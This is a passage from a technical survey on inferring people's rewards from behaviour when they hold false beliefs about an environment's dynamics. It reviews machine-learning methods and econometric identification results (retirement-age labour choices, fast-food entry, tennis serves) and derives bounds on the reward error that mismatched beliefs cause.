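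The false beliefs had little effect on the scores. The exact planner did not model them and still scored 97.5% and 98.9%, about the same as for an agent with no bias. An overconfident agent mostly still heads for the right cell, and finding the best cell is enough for a high score. Algorithm 1 could have learned the overconfidence from 7,000 known rewards, yet it did worse than a network that assumed optimality. The largest gains from learning came from the noisy agents with changing preferences. The scrambled controls of Reddy and colleagues involved a much more serious misconception, and there an observer who assumed the true dynamics failed. The grid experiment is therefore weak evidence about false dynamics beliefs in either direction. Shah and colleagues also did not check whether the network's weights had come to represent the agents' beliefs.

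### Good predictions from useless rewards

When Shah and colleagues left out the optimal starting point, the average score of the joint fit fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. One might expect such a fit to predict behaviour badly as well, but it predicted behaviour better than any other method. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the fit that started from an optimal planner. It was also the most accurate method for each of the other eleven agents. The exact planner, which had inferred the best rewards for the optimal agent, predicted only 25.7% of that agent's actions. (Several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard to reach.)

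A planner and a reward can both be wrong in ways that cancel out, and their errors can still cancel when the environment's walls change. An observer therefore cannot choose between joint fits of the two by testing how well they predict behavior, even in a changed environment.

Starting from an optimal planner prevents this only if the person is close to optimal. The person with the rewired buttons is not, and if we assume they are, the best explanation of their choices is that they want Y.

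### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Algorithm 1 learns how rewards produce behaviour and then uses this to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. They reran the benchmark of Shah and colleagues with the same total of 7,000 known rewards, 5,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. Their network scored close to the maximum for all twelve agents and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on every one. The known rewards thus contained enough information, and Algorithm 1 probably lost some of it because its planner is approximate.

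The approach also works when behaviour is systematically wrong. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled the mirror image of its goal without ever reaching for the goal itself. The researchers trained new policies on the inferred rewards and scored them on a scale where 1 means at the goal and 0 means no closer than at the start. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 reward-labelled states in each, the policies scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for policies trained on the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score was 0.50.

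This method neither requires nor recovers the person's belief about the dynamics. It assumes that behaviour relates to rewards in the same way in the training examples and in later use, so it can account for any bias that stays the same across both. An observer who wants to correct the person's mistake, or predict what the person will do once they understand the system, still has to infer the belief.

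### Tying the belief to observed transitions

The remaining methods mostly study one task at a time, so they cannot use changes of goal to separate belief from reward. Herman and colleagues look for the parameters that make the whole record most probable, which means maximising the sum over all recorded steps of

log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)

The policy π depends on the reward and the belief B, while the second term depends only on the true dynamics P. If B and P have separate parameters, only the choices provide evidence about the belief and the reward, and all the ambiguity described earlier remains.

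In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so that B equals P. The observer can then use the transitions to help estimate the belief, and the choices to help estimate the dynamics. For example, if a demonstrator always walks around a forest, the observer may infer that walking through it is unreliable, even without seeing anyone try. A dislike of forests would explain the same detour, so the inference also depends on how freely the reward may vary.

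Herman and colleagues tested joint estimation on a grid made from a satellite image, where a simulated demonstrator's moves succeeded 80% of the time in open terrain and 30% of the time in forest. The unknowns were two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. Estimating them together took far fewer demonstrations than estimating the dynamics first and the reward afterwards, and the results carried over better to a second satellite image used only for testing. The method recovered a reward and the true dynamics from one task. The experiment assumed that the demonstrator had no false belief about the dynamics, so the method could not have recovered one. They leave the difference between the demonstrator's belief and the real dynamics to future work.

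### A prior that favours accurate beliefs

Instead of setting B equal to P, an observer can treat accuracy as a matter of degree. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average over recorded steps of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

The second term is a prior. It represents the assumption, made before looking at the choices, that the person's belief predicts the real transitions well, and λ sets the strength of that assumption. At λ = 0 the transitions have no influence on the belief, and a very large λ forces the belief to match them. Wei and colleagues liken Herman and colleagues' method to a very small λ, but when B equals P, the objective of Herman and colleagues' method is the one above with λ = 1.

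They warn that without such a term, a fit may attribute the demonstrator's actions to falsely optimistic beliefs about the dynamics instead of high rewards. In a five-by-five grid where diagonal moves were impossible, the fit with λ = 0.001 inferred a belief that they were possible, mostly towards the goal. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 10, these imaginary moves became rarer, and the high inferred rewards lay closer to the true goal.

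The simulated demonstrator in that grid understood its moves, but the prior can do harm when the person is mistaken. With the rewired buttons, the true chances are the reverse of the believed ones. If all the rewards are unknown, any nonzero gap between the believed chances fits the choices perfectly, so the prior alone determines the estimate. With any positive λ, the method then selects the true chances and infers that the person wants Y. Adding more tasks with unknown rewards does not change this.

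Now suppose the observer knows that X is worth 2 more than Y in task 1, where the log odds of pressing left are 1.6. The choices favour a gap of 0.8 and the prior favours −0.8. The table shows the compromise at each of the three strengths in Wei and colleagues' grid, assuming unlimited data. The last column applies the inferred gap to task 3, where the log odds are 2.4.

| Strength of the prior, λ | Inferred gap (the person's gap is 0.8) | Inferred worth of X minus Y in task 3 (truly 3) |
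|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 10 | −0.65 | −3.7 |

A moderate prior makes the inferred preference four times too strong, and a strong one reverses it. If the person is badly mistaken and a reward is known, the observer does best with almost no prior. Without a known reward, the prior leads the observer to conclude that the person believes the true dynamics, the assumption the observer wanted to avoid.

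Wei and colleagues instead aimed to learn effective policies from few demonstrations. Given ten expert demonstrations for each simulated walking or running robot, their algorithms did better than the alternatives in six of nine settings. These experts had no known misconceptions, and Wei and colleagues leave suitable priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

### Inverse rational control

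Neuroscientists who study foraging animals face the same problem, with the added difficulty that the animal cannot see everything that matters. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that the animal knows the structure of its task but may be wrong about its parameters. In their example, food appears and disappears in two closed boxes, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes, or press a button to open one. It acts on its current estimate of whether each box holds food, which it updates using its possibly false beliefs about the task.

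Six numbers describe those beliefs. Four set how quickly food appears and disappears in each box, and two govern the colours. Three more numbers describe the penalty for pressing the button, the penalty for walking, and the small reward for resting between the boxes. The reward for food is fixed at 1, and the other rewards and penalties are measured relative to it. With so few unknowns, a long record can separate many of their effects. For instance, a belief that food returns quickly should shorten the wait before the next visit to a box, whereas a high penalty for walking should discourage changing boxes.

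Wu and colleagues tested the method on one simulated agent in one task, over 5,000 time steps. The agent overestimated how quickly food appeared and disappeared. For example, it believed that food appeared in the first box with probability 0.20 per step, when the true probability was 0.15. The estimates came close to the agent's own parameters, and a second agent built from them behaved much like the first. However, the estimates overstated the agent's optimism about finding food and compensated with a larger penalty for pressing the button, which shows that belief and reward can nearly substitute for each other even in this small family of models. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them.

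A later version by Kwon, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2020) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. According to Wei and colleagues, it first trains a policy across many environments with known parameters, then uses that policy to search for the parameters that explain an agent's behaviour. These environments train the model of a rational agent and provide no further observations of the agent under study. Relying on them also limits the method to cases where the observer can say in advance which environments are possible.

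The small family makes the inference possible, but it can also mislead. If the animal has a misconception that the nine numbers cannot express, such as a superstition that the two boxes fill together, its effects will distort the estimated rates or costs. Wu and colleagues suggest adding such misconceptions to the model and testing for them, but this works only for those that somebody has thought of.

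### Ratings of a robot's behaviour

People also express preferences by judging what a machine does, and false beliefs can distort these judgements too. A person who wants speed may still give a low rating to a robot's quick route past some glasses, wrongly believing that the robot is clumsy and will break them. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that earlier methods implicitly assume the person has a correct belief about the robot's dynamics.

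Gong and Zhang's method infers the reward and the belief together from ratings. It is Bayesian, estimating a probability distribution over the parameters of both, and it depends on prior distributions for whatever the ratings don't determine. It infers one reward function and does not rely on the goal changing between tasks. They tested it in a simulated domain and with human participants whose bias came from the robot's appearance. They report that it recovered the true preferences, while methods that did not model the belief could get them completely wrong. This is rare evidence from people that modelling a false belief can improve an inferred reward, but it comes from their ratings rather than their actions.

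Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show that people's feedback can reflect what they believe about an environment as well as what they want, and that standard reward learning can infer a false preference from feedback based on a misconception.

### Rewards first, beliefs second

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) includes a result on the order in which an observer can learn what people want and what they believe. It models people who start with a prior belief, possibly an incorrect one, and can, with effort, learn more before they choose. Three sets of observed characteristics each affect a different part of the model, so the observer can see how choices change when only one part varies. From this variation, the observer can identify some of what people want without knowing their belief, but only certain features of the rest. Once the observer has identified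 everything people want, their choices reveal the belief as well.

Tasks with known rewards follow the same order, with the rewards first and then the belief. The joint methods try to learn both at once, and the table lists what each uses in place of a known reward. The first and third rows use known rewards and are included for comparison.

| Method | What is shared | What the observer knows | What breaks the tie |
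|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | One planner across tasks | Rewards in 7,000 tasks | Known rewards |
| Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 2 | One planner across tasks | The true dynamics | A nearly optimal starting point |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | One relation between behaviour and reward | Rewards in the training tasks | Known rewards |
| Herman and colleagues | One set of parameters for belief and true dynamics | Observed transitions, reward features | An accurate belief |
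| Wei and colleagues | Nothing across tasks | Observed transitions | A prior for accurate beliefs |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing across tasks | The task's structure, the worth of food | A small family of models |
| Gong and Zhang | Nothing across tasks | Ratings of the robot's behaviour | Priors on belief and reward |

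## Results from economics on recovering beliefs and payoffs from choices

Dynamic discrete choice models in economics have the same mathematics as reward inference, and so the same ambiguity between what people believe and what they want. Most economists assume this ambiguity away. A few have recovered both beliefs and rewards (which they call payoffs) from choices without changing the person's goal, by using other variation such as the time left before a deadline or a competitor's position.

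### Rational expectations

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that B equals P. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, describe this assumption as the status quo in many areas of economics. Part of its appeal is that the observed transitions then determine the belief, leaving only the rewards unknown.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices determine the rewards only once researchers fix the discount factor, the distribution of the fleeting tastes, and the current and future rewards of one reference action.

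The assumption of rational expectations can also be false, for reasons reviewed in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018). People cannot learn the true probabilities by watching an earlier generation if conditions have since changed or if they see only part of that generation's history. Surveys also show that people misjudge their chances of survival, which leads the young to save about 30% too little.

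### A deadline in place of new tasks

An and colleagues show that a researcher can drop the assumption when decisions end at a known time, such as whether to work in each year until retirement. The person's belief and rewards stay the same, but there is less future to consider as the end approaches. In the last year, only the immediate reward of working matters. A year earlier, the person also considers how working will affect next year's income. If the log odds of working are 0.5 in the last year and 0.7 the year before, at the same current income, the extra 0.2 comes from how the person expects working to affect the next year. Comparing periods therefore helps separate beliefs from rewards, as comparing tasks does under the shared-belief assumption.

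Let πₜ and Vₜ be the policy and value function in period *t*, and let a₀ be a reference action. The log odds are

log [πₜ(a | s) / πₜ(a₀ | s)] = r(s, a) − r(s, a₀) + γ Σₛ′ [B(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, a₀)] Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Subtracting the same equation for the previous period removes the rewards:

change in log odds = γ Σₛ′ [B(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, a₀)] × change in Vₜ₊₁(s′)

This is still a product of two unknowns, like D = γΔV in the many-task problem. But here a second equation links the value functions of successive periods. The value of a state equals the long-run value of the reference action minus the logarithm of its probability, so

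change in Vₜ(s) = −(change in log πₜ(a₀ | s)) + γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a₀) × change in Vₜ₊₁(s′)

The reward has dropped out again. An and colleagues use the first of these two equations to eliminate the values from the second, which leaves an equation containing only measured choice probabilities and the belief. This equation is linear in two unknown matrices that depend on the belief, each with |S| − 1 rows and columns, and enough periods determine both. In tasks without a deadline, nothing relates the value function of one task to that of the next, which is why an arbitrary matrix M could come between belief and values.

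The person's choices still leave one ambiguity about their belief. If they thought low income 5 percentage points more likely and high income 5 points less likely, whatever their current income and whatever they did, every option would lose the same amount of value and their choices would stay the same. To recover the whole belief, the observer therefore has to know the person's next-state probabilities for at least one action in one state. Like the ambiguity that known-reward tasks leave, this one hardly matters to an observer who only wants to infer the rewards.

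### Periods, assumptions and rank conditions

An observer who knows the belief for one action in one state needs 2|S| consecutive periods, where |S| is the number of states. An observer who knows it for one action in every state needs |S| + 1. With 25 states, the first observer needs 50 periods and the second needs 26. Both need slightly fewer if they see the last period, because choices in that period directly reveal the differences between immediate rewards. To recover the rewards as well, An and colleagues set the reward of one action to zero in every state.

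The argument also requires a known discount factor, a known distribution of the fleeting tastes, and a person who does not learn during the observed periods. An observer who knows the belief for a whole action and observes 2|S| periods can also recover the discount factor.

The two rank conditions each require a matrix to be invertible. The first matrix contains the differences between the believed effects of some action and those of the reference action. The second is a square matrix of changes in log odds with 2|S| − 2 rows, and an observer can check from the data whether it is invertible. The second condition fails when behaviour does not change over time, and it nearly fails far from the deadline, where the changes are small and the change in values in one period is almost a fixed linear function of the change in the next. Extra early periods therefore mostly repeat information.

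### Problems without a last period

If there is no last period, the person follows the same decision rule in every period, and the observer needs another source of variation. An and colleagues add a second state variable, *w*, such as a macroeconomic indicator. They assume that the person knows how *w* evolves, that *w* evolves separately from the first variable, *x*, and that the reward of each action is linear in *w*. Equal steps in *w* then change the current reward by equal amounts, so taking differences twice removes that reward from the log odds of choosing one action over another. Any remaining curvature comes from expected future rewards, and the observer can use it to recover the person's belief about *x*.

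The person's correct understanding of *w* provides a reference point, like the plainly labelled buttons in the two-button example. But the design's requirements are demanding, because *w* must have at least two more values than *x*, and the observer must know both the reward and the believed effects of one action in every state.

### Simulated choices

An and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people choosing between two actions. The version with a deadline had three states and six periods, and the true rewards for acting were −2, 0.4 and 2.1. When the people held false beliefs but the method assumed rational expectations, the estimates were −2.53, 0.24 and 2.56 with a sample of 2,500. These errors, of 22% to 40%, did not shrink with more data. Estimating the beliefs along with the rewards gave −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13.

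The estimates of the beliefs were much less precise. With 2,500 people, the standard errors of the believed probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.39. Without a deadline, the two unknown probabilities had standard errors of 0.31 and 0.40. The inferred rewards can therefore be nearly right even when the belief is almost unknown, partly because choices close to a deadline depend mainly on immediate rewards.

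### Women's work and household income

The real data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. An and colleagues used data on 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 and treated 60 as the last age at which the decision is made. They sorted household income into low (up to $17,000), medium (up to $150,000) and high. They assumed that all the women had the same beliefs and rewards, and that high-income households in which the wife works predict their income correctly. The table shows the results for households in which the wife does not work.

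| Income this year | Believed chance of low, medium, high income next year | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.4%, 35.5%, 25.2% | 74.7%, 25.0%, 0.2% |
| Medium | 24.3%, 55.6%, 20.1% | 6.9%, 92.1%, 1.1% |
| High | 45.0%, 30.5%, 24.5% | 0.7%, 23.7%, 75.6% |

Taken literally, this means that a household with an income above $150,000 a year believes it has a 45% chance of falling to $17,000 or less within a year. That is hard to believe, and there are reasons to doubt that the data can support such precise claims about beliefs.

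Behaviour changes little with age. In the fitted model, a low-income woman works with probability 46.0% at 58, 46.3% at 59 and 47.6% at 60, and between 55 and 56 the probability changes by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if all 1,767 women had had low incomes at the same age, the sampling error in each probability would have been about 1.2 points. An and colleagues report that the matrix of changes has full rank, but sampling noise gives almost any estimated matrix full rank.

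The method also attributes to beliefs anything else that changes with age, such as health, pensions or a husband's retirement. In addition, the choices depend only weakly on the belief, so they contain little information about it. When An and colleagues replaced the estimated beliefs with the actual probabilities, which was a drastic change, the predicted chance of working at 55 rose by only about 1.5 percentage points for low and medium incomes and fell by 3.8 for high ones.

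The inferred rewards also differed. The reward for working was highest for medium-income women under the estimated beliefs and for high-income women under rational expectations, but the standard errors are too large to establish either ranking. The journal version, An, Hu and Xiao (2021), also concludes that workers do not hold rational expectations about income. The data may well reject rational expectations combined with the model's other assumptions, but they are weak evidence for the particular beliefs estimated.

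### Beliefs about a competitor

What happens next to a firm depends partly on what its rivals do, so its belief about a rival plays the same role as a dynamics belief. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) recover such beliefs with an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that some variable affects the belief but does not directly affect the reward. They apply this method to McDonald's and Burger King competing over store locations in the UK, where the variable is the rival's store network in the previous year. That network affects the rival's costs, and therefore what the firm expects the rival to do, but they assume it does not directly affect the firm's own profit.

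As a simplified one-shot example, suppose a firm's log odds of opening a store equal 1 minus twice the probability it assigns to its rival opening one in the same market.

| Market | Actual chance that the rival opens | Firm's log odds of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Near the rival's stores, first kind | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Near the rival's stores, second kind | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Far from the rival's stores | 0.8 | 0 |

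If all the firm's beliefs were correct, its log odds would fall in proportion to the rise in the rival's actual chance of opening. The fall from the first row to the third would then be 1.5 times the fall from the first to the second. It is only 0.75 times as large, so the observer can tell that some belief is wrong without knowing the profits. To find out which one, the observer needs to know the firm's beliefs at two points. If the firm judges both nearby markets correctly, the first two rows give the 1 and the 2, and the third row then implies a believed chance of 0.5 instead of 0.8. An observer who assumed that all the beliefs were correct and fitted a straight line to the three rows would estimate the effect of competition at about 1.1 instead of 2.

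Aguirregabiria and Magesan likewise assumed correct beliefs in markets close to the rival's network and left beliefs about more distant markets free. They found significant evidence of biased beliefs. When they imposed correct beliefs everywhere, they substantially underestimated the effect of competition, as in the example. The result depends on the firms being right about nearby markets, which choices alone cannot confirm.

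### Tennis serves

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which the reward is obviously 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust give it as an example of how an observer can identify what people believe when the reward is known and the form of the belief is restricted.

On each serve, the player aims left, right or at the receiver's body. The relevant belief is how likely the serve is to land in, and how likely the player is to win the rally if it does, given the direction, the score and the recent history of serves. Anderson and colleagues described this belief with 32 parameters, added one for noise, and fitted the model to data from ten pairings of elite men, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing.

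They also compared three planning horizons, in which the server tries to win the whole service game, the current point, or only the current serve. Planning for the point fitted best in four pairings, for the serve in three, and for the whole game in one. In the other two, a purely descriptive model of the choices fitted better than all three.

The inferred belief depends heavily on how far ahead the person is assumed to plan. If Rafael Nadal plans for the whole game when serving to Roger Federer, his choices imply beliefs under which he would win 64% of his service games. If he plans only for the point, the figure is 81%, close to the 79% he actually won. An observer who knows the reward but assumes the wrong planning horizon can therefore wrongly conclude that the person holds a false belief.

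Anderson and colleagues calculate that better serve directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic did not adapt. They attribute the shortfall more to false beliefs than to poor planning, because under the beliefs they usually infer, planning further ahead would gain the servers almost nothing. But their estimates probably understate how wrong the beliefs are. Anderson and colleagues fit the same 32 numbers to both where players serve and what happens next, which pulls the inferred beliefs towards the truth, much like the prior for accurate beliefs used by Wei and colleagues.

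Researchers disagree about whether the best players make such mistakes at all. If servers choose well and receivers respond well, every serve direction should win equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates match this prediction very closely. Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances of winning the point in nine of their ten pairings, but in only two when their model ignores the directions of earlier serves. Players may also enjoy some ways of winning more than others, and in a model that rewards only the win, that preference would appear as a belief.

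### From these designs to one person with many goals

| Design | Belief | Reward | Horizon | What the observer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, with a deadline | Fixed | Fixed, unknown | Shrinks each period | Belief for one action in one state |
| An and colleagues, without a deadline | Fixed | Varies with *w* in a straight line | Endless | How *w* evolves, and one action's reward and believed effects |
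| Aguirregabiria and Magesan | Varies with the rival's network | Unaffected by the rival's network, unknown | Not used to identify beliefs | Beliefs at two points |
| Anderson and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed, known | Three candidates compared | The reward and the form of the belief |
| Many tasks without a deadline | Fixed | Differs between tasks | Endless | Rewards in some tasks, or part of the belief |

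Deadlines look like the most useful addition to the many-task design. An and colleagues consider a single set of rewards, but their argument extends to several. The reward cancels within each task, and the remaining equations contain only the belief, so an observer can pool them across tasks. A task observed for *P* consecutive periods supplies P − 2 sets of equations. By counting, *n* tasks are enough when

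n(P − 2) ≥ 2|S| − 2

With 25 states, this allows one task observed for 50 periods, 12 tasks for six periods each, or 48 tasks for three periods each. The observer does not need to know any of the rewards. This is consistent with the earlier result that no number of unknown-reward tasks identifies an unrestricted belief, which concerned tasks without a deadline, where each task supplies only one policy. Several short tasks should work better than one long one, because early periods of the same task mostly repeat each other, while a new reward leads to a different policy and a different pattern of changes.

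Once the observer knows the belief, they can recover each task's reward up to a constant if nothing is at stake after the deadline. Choices in the last period reveal the reward differences between actions. Choices in the period before it reveal the values of the states, provided that the belief meets the condition that Cao and colleagues give for known dynamics.

The many-task design already shares An and colleagues' assumptions of a fixed belief, a known discount factor and a constant noise level. The new requirements are that the person knows how much time is left and that their wants don't change as it runs out. If they choose less carefully in a hurry, the observer will mistake the extra noise for a change in values. An and colleagues could estimate choice probabilities by pooling many women, each of whom approached 60 only once. A single person would instead have to repeat each task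 many times, and reach every state at every stage, without learning from the experience.

The exclusion restriction also applies when some feature of the state, such as wind strength in a steering task, changes what actions lead to but not what the person wants. If the observer is sure that the person judges two wind strengths correctly, choices at those strengths can reveal the reward, and choices at other strengths can then reveal the belief. A lesson from the tennis study is that, even when rewards are known, the observer must also know how far ahead the person plans. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead in a long task can seem to believe that distant goals are out of reach.

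## Errors in inferred rewards when beliefs differ slightly between tasks

A person's belief about the dynamics may differ slightly between tasks. A method that assumes a shared belief will still fit a single compromise belief and use it to interpret every task. When the person's belief in a task differs from the compromise, the method attributes the effect of that difference on their behavior to the reward, which causes an error in the inferred reward for that task. The size of this error depends on how far the beliefs differ and how much the person has at stake.

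### A formula for the error

The formula below does not come from a published source, but it follows in a few lines from the softmax model and the soft Bellman equation. Let Bᵢ be the person's belief in task *i*, let Vᵢ be the value function the person computes with it, and let T be the compromise belief. The person's long-run values are

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Bᵢ(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

The method looks for a reward that explains the policy πᵢ under T. According to the one-task formula of Cao and colleagues, one such reward is log πᵢ(a | s) + Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′). The first two terms add up to Qᵢ(s, a), so substituting the equation above gives

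inferred reward = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ [Bᵢ(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] Vᵢ(s′)

Every other reward that explains the policy under T differs from this one by potential shaping.

The second term is the error. It is positive when the person expected more from an action than they would have under the compromise belief, and the observer then concludes that the person likes the action for its own sake. For example, someone might take a mountain path because they trust it on that particular day. If the path is unreliable under the compromise belief, the observer infers that the person enjoys walking on it.

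In the two-button example, suppose the compromise belief puts the chance of X at 0.9 after left and 0.1 after right, but in one task the person believes 0.8 and 0.2. If X is worth 4 more than Y in that task, the error is (0.8 − 0.9) × 4 = −0.4 for left and (0.2 − 0.1) × 4 = 0.4 for right, so the person seems to dislike the left button and like the right one. The observer can also explain the same presses by supposing that the person has no feelings about the buttons and that X is worth only 3 more than Y. The two explanations differ by potential shaping under the compromise belief, so the observer cannot tell from the presses which is right.

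### The size of the error

The differences Bᵢ − T sum to zero over the next states, so adding a constant to Vᵢ changes nothing, and only the range of Vᵢ (its largest value minus its smallest) matters. This gives the bound

|error| ≤ γ × ½ Σₛ′ |Bᵢ(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)| × range of Vᵢ

Half the summed difference is the amount of probability that the two beliefs place on different next states. The error reaches the bound when all of that probability moves from the worst state to the best one.

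If the rewards in a task span a range of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the values span at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. When the summed difference between the beliefs is 0.1, they assign 5 percentage points of probability to different outcomes. The error in the inferred rewards can then be as large as 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, almost half the range of the rewards.

Longer horizons allow larger errors. For the same disagreement, the largest possible error is 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 4.95 at 0.99. Real errors will often be smaller, because an action usually leads to neighbouring states with similar values. If the values of the possible next states differ by at most 1, the error at a discount factor of 0.9 is at most 0.045.

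### One unusual task among ten

Suppose a method fits one belief to ten tasks with known rewards. The person holds the same belief in nine of them and a belief that differs by a total of 0.5 in the tenth. If the method weights the tasks equally, the fitted belief lies a tenth of the way, or 0.05, from the common belief towards the unusual one. The observer then uses the fitted belief to infer unknown rewards in ten further tasks, where the person again holds the common belief in nine and the unusual one in the tenth. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values that span 10, the error in each of the nine ordinary tasks is at most 0.9 × 0.025 × 10, or about 0.23. In the unusual task, the fitted belief differs from the person's by 0.45, and the error can reach about 2.0, twice the range of the rewards.

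Giving every task equal weight is a simplification. In a known-reward task, if the long-run values stay at their true levels, the soft Bellman error under T is γ Σ (Bᵢ − T) Vᵢ. The same quantity would enter the inferred reward if the reward were unknown. Inverse soft Q-learning penalises the square of this error, so tasks with more at stake get more weight in determining T. When an action has only two possible results, the weight is proportional to the square of the difference in value between them. An unusual task in which this difference is three times as large therefore counts as much as nine ordinary ones.

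The table gives the bounds for several arrangements. It assumes that values span 10 in the tasks whose rewards the observer has to infer.

| Tasks used to fit the belief | Weight of the unusual belief | Largest error, ordinary task | Largest error, unusual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary, one unusual, equal weights | 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.03 |
| 99 ordinary, one unusual, equal weights | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.23 |
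| Nine ordinary, one unusual with triple stakes | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| The unusual task only | 1 | 2.25 | 0 |

The last row matters because known-reward tasks are often few and artificial. If the person thinks differently in the experimenter's test task than in everyday tasks, the observer will learn the test-task belief accurately, then misinterpret the person's everyday behavior by assuming the same belief applies there.

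A compromise belief can also be one the person never holds. Suppose that in half of the tasks someone thinks the left button gives X with probability 0.9 and the right button with probability 0.1, and in the other half thinks the reverse. Averaging the two beliefs equally gives a probability of 0.5 for each button. Under that belief the buttons do the same thing, so no preference between X and Y can explain why the person ever favours one button over the other.

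### More data and more tasks

The error does not depend on the number of recorded choices. More data from task *i* make the estimate of πᵢ more precise, but the reward estimate still converges to the true reward plus the error. A confidence interval that accounts only for sampling noise will therefore shrink around the wrong value.

If most tasks share a belief, adding more tasks moves the compromise towards that belief. The rewards inferred for the ordinary tasks then become more accurate, but the reward inferred for the unusual task becomes slightly less accurate, as the second row of the table shows. If the person's belief instead varies a little in every task, adding tasks moves the compromise towards the average belief, but the belief in each task still deviates from that average.

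If an observer wants to infer only what several tasks have in common, such as a general dislike of effort, the errors average out when the deviations in belief are unrelated to the goals. But if the person tends to be optimistic about whatever they currently want, Bᵢ favours states with high Vᵢ. The observer then overestimates how much the person likes actions aimed at the goal in every task, and averaging does not remove the error.

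### What restricted rewards reveal

The error can't be detected if rewards can be any function of states and actions, but restricting the rewards makes part of it detectable as a poor fit.

Suppose the example also has a middle button, and the compromise belief puts the chance of X at 0.9 after left, 0.5 after middle and 0.1 after right. In one task, the person puts the chance after left at 0.8 and agrees about the other two. X is worth 4 more than Y to the person, so the log odds of their choices are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for left against middle and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for middle against right. Under the compromise belief both gaps are 0.4, so the first comparison implies that X is worth 3 more than Y and the second implies 4. An observer who assumes that the person cares only about outcomes has to use one value for both comparisons. A value of 3.5 predicts log odds of 1.4 for each, which is 0.2 too high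 for the first and 0.2 too low for the second.

The observer can tell from that misfit that something is wrong, but can't see that the inferred worth is still off by 0.5. The restriction has turned part of the original mistake into visible misfit and left the rest as hidden error in the worth. The size of each part depends on the direction of the mistake. If the person had put the chances at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, both gaps would have shrunk to 0.3, a worth of 3 would have fitted perfectly, and the observer would have had no warning.

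### Acting on the inferred reward

Predictions of what the person will do in the same task are unaffected, because the errors in the reward and the belief cancel. The errors cause problems when a machine optimises the inferred reward under the true dynamics P.

Suppose left actually gives X 55% of the time and right gives it 50%, and the machine must press one button for the person who values X at 4 more than Y. Left is better by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. But if the machine uses the reward that includes a dislike of left and a liking for right, it calculates that right is better by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and presses the wrong button. If it uses the other explanation, in which X is worth 3 more than Y and the buttons do not matter, it correctly presses left.

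The two rewards are interchangeable under the compromise belief but not under the true dynamics. In general, if the method's choice among the equivalent rewards adds potential shaping by a function *h*, a machine that plans with P in effect optimises

rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ [Bᵢ(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] Vᵢ(s′) + γ Σₛ′ [T(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] h(s′)

The last term remains even when T equals Bᵢ, if the person's belief is false and neither the data nor the assumptions determine *h*. It therefore does not come from differences between tasks.

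Errors also accumulate over time. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most ε for every state and action, the error in any policy's total reward is at most ε/(1 − γ). A policy that is best under the inferred reward can therefore lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) of true reward. This bound is 4.5 out of a possible 10 for the nine ordinary tasks, but it exceeds 10 for the unusual task and so provides no guarantee there. The loss would reach these limits only if the error favoured the worse action at every step.

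Lazzati and Metelli define the loss from a wrong reward by how the reward is used, so the same inferred reward can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. When the reward is used to plan in a new environment, the loss is the true reward forgone by following the chosen policy there. When it is used to judge how much better one course of events is than another, the loss is the error in that comparison.

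### Error-propagation bounds

The error term has a close relative in published work on a different problem, in which the person understands the environment and the observer has to estimate it from samples. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, considered a person who always takes a best action. They described all the rewards that would make this behaviour optimal, first under the true dynamics P and then under the observer's estimate P̂. Their Theorem 3.1 starts from any reward *r* in the first set, with value function V. It proves that the second set contains a reward r̂ such that, for every state and action,

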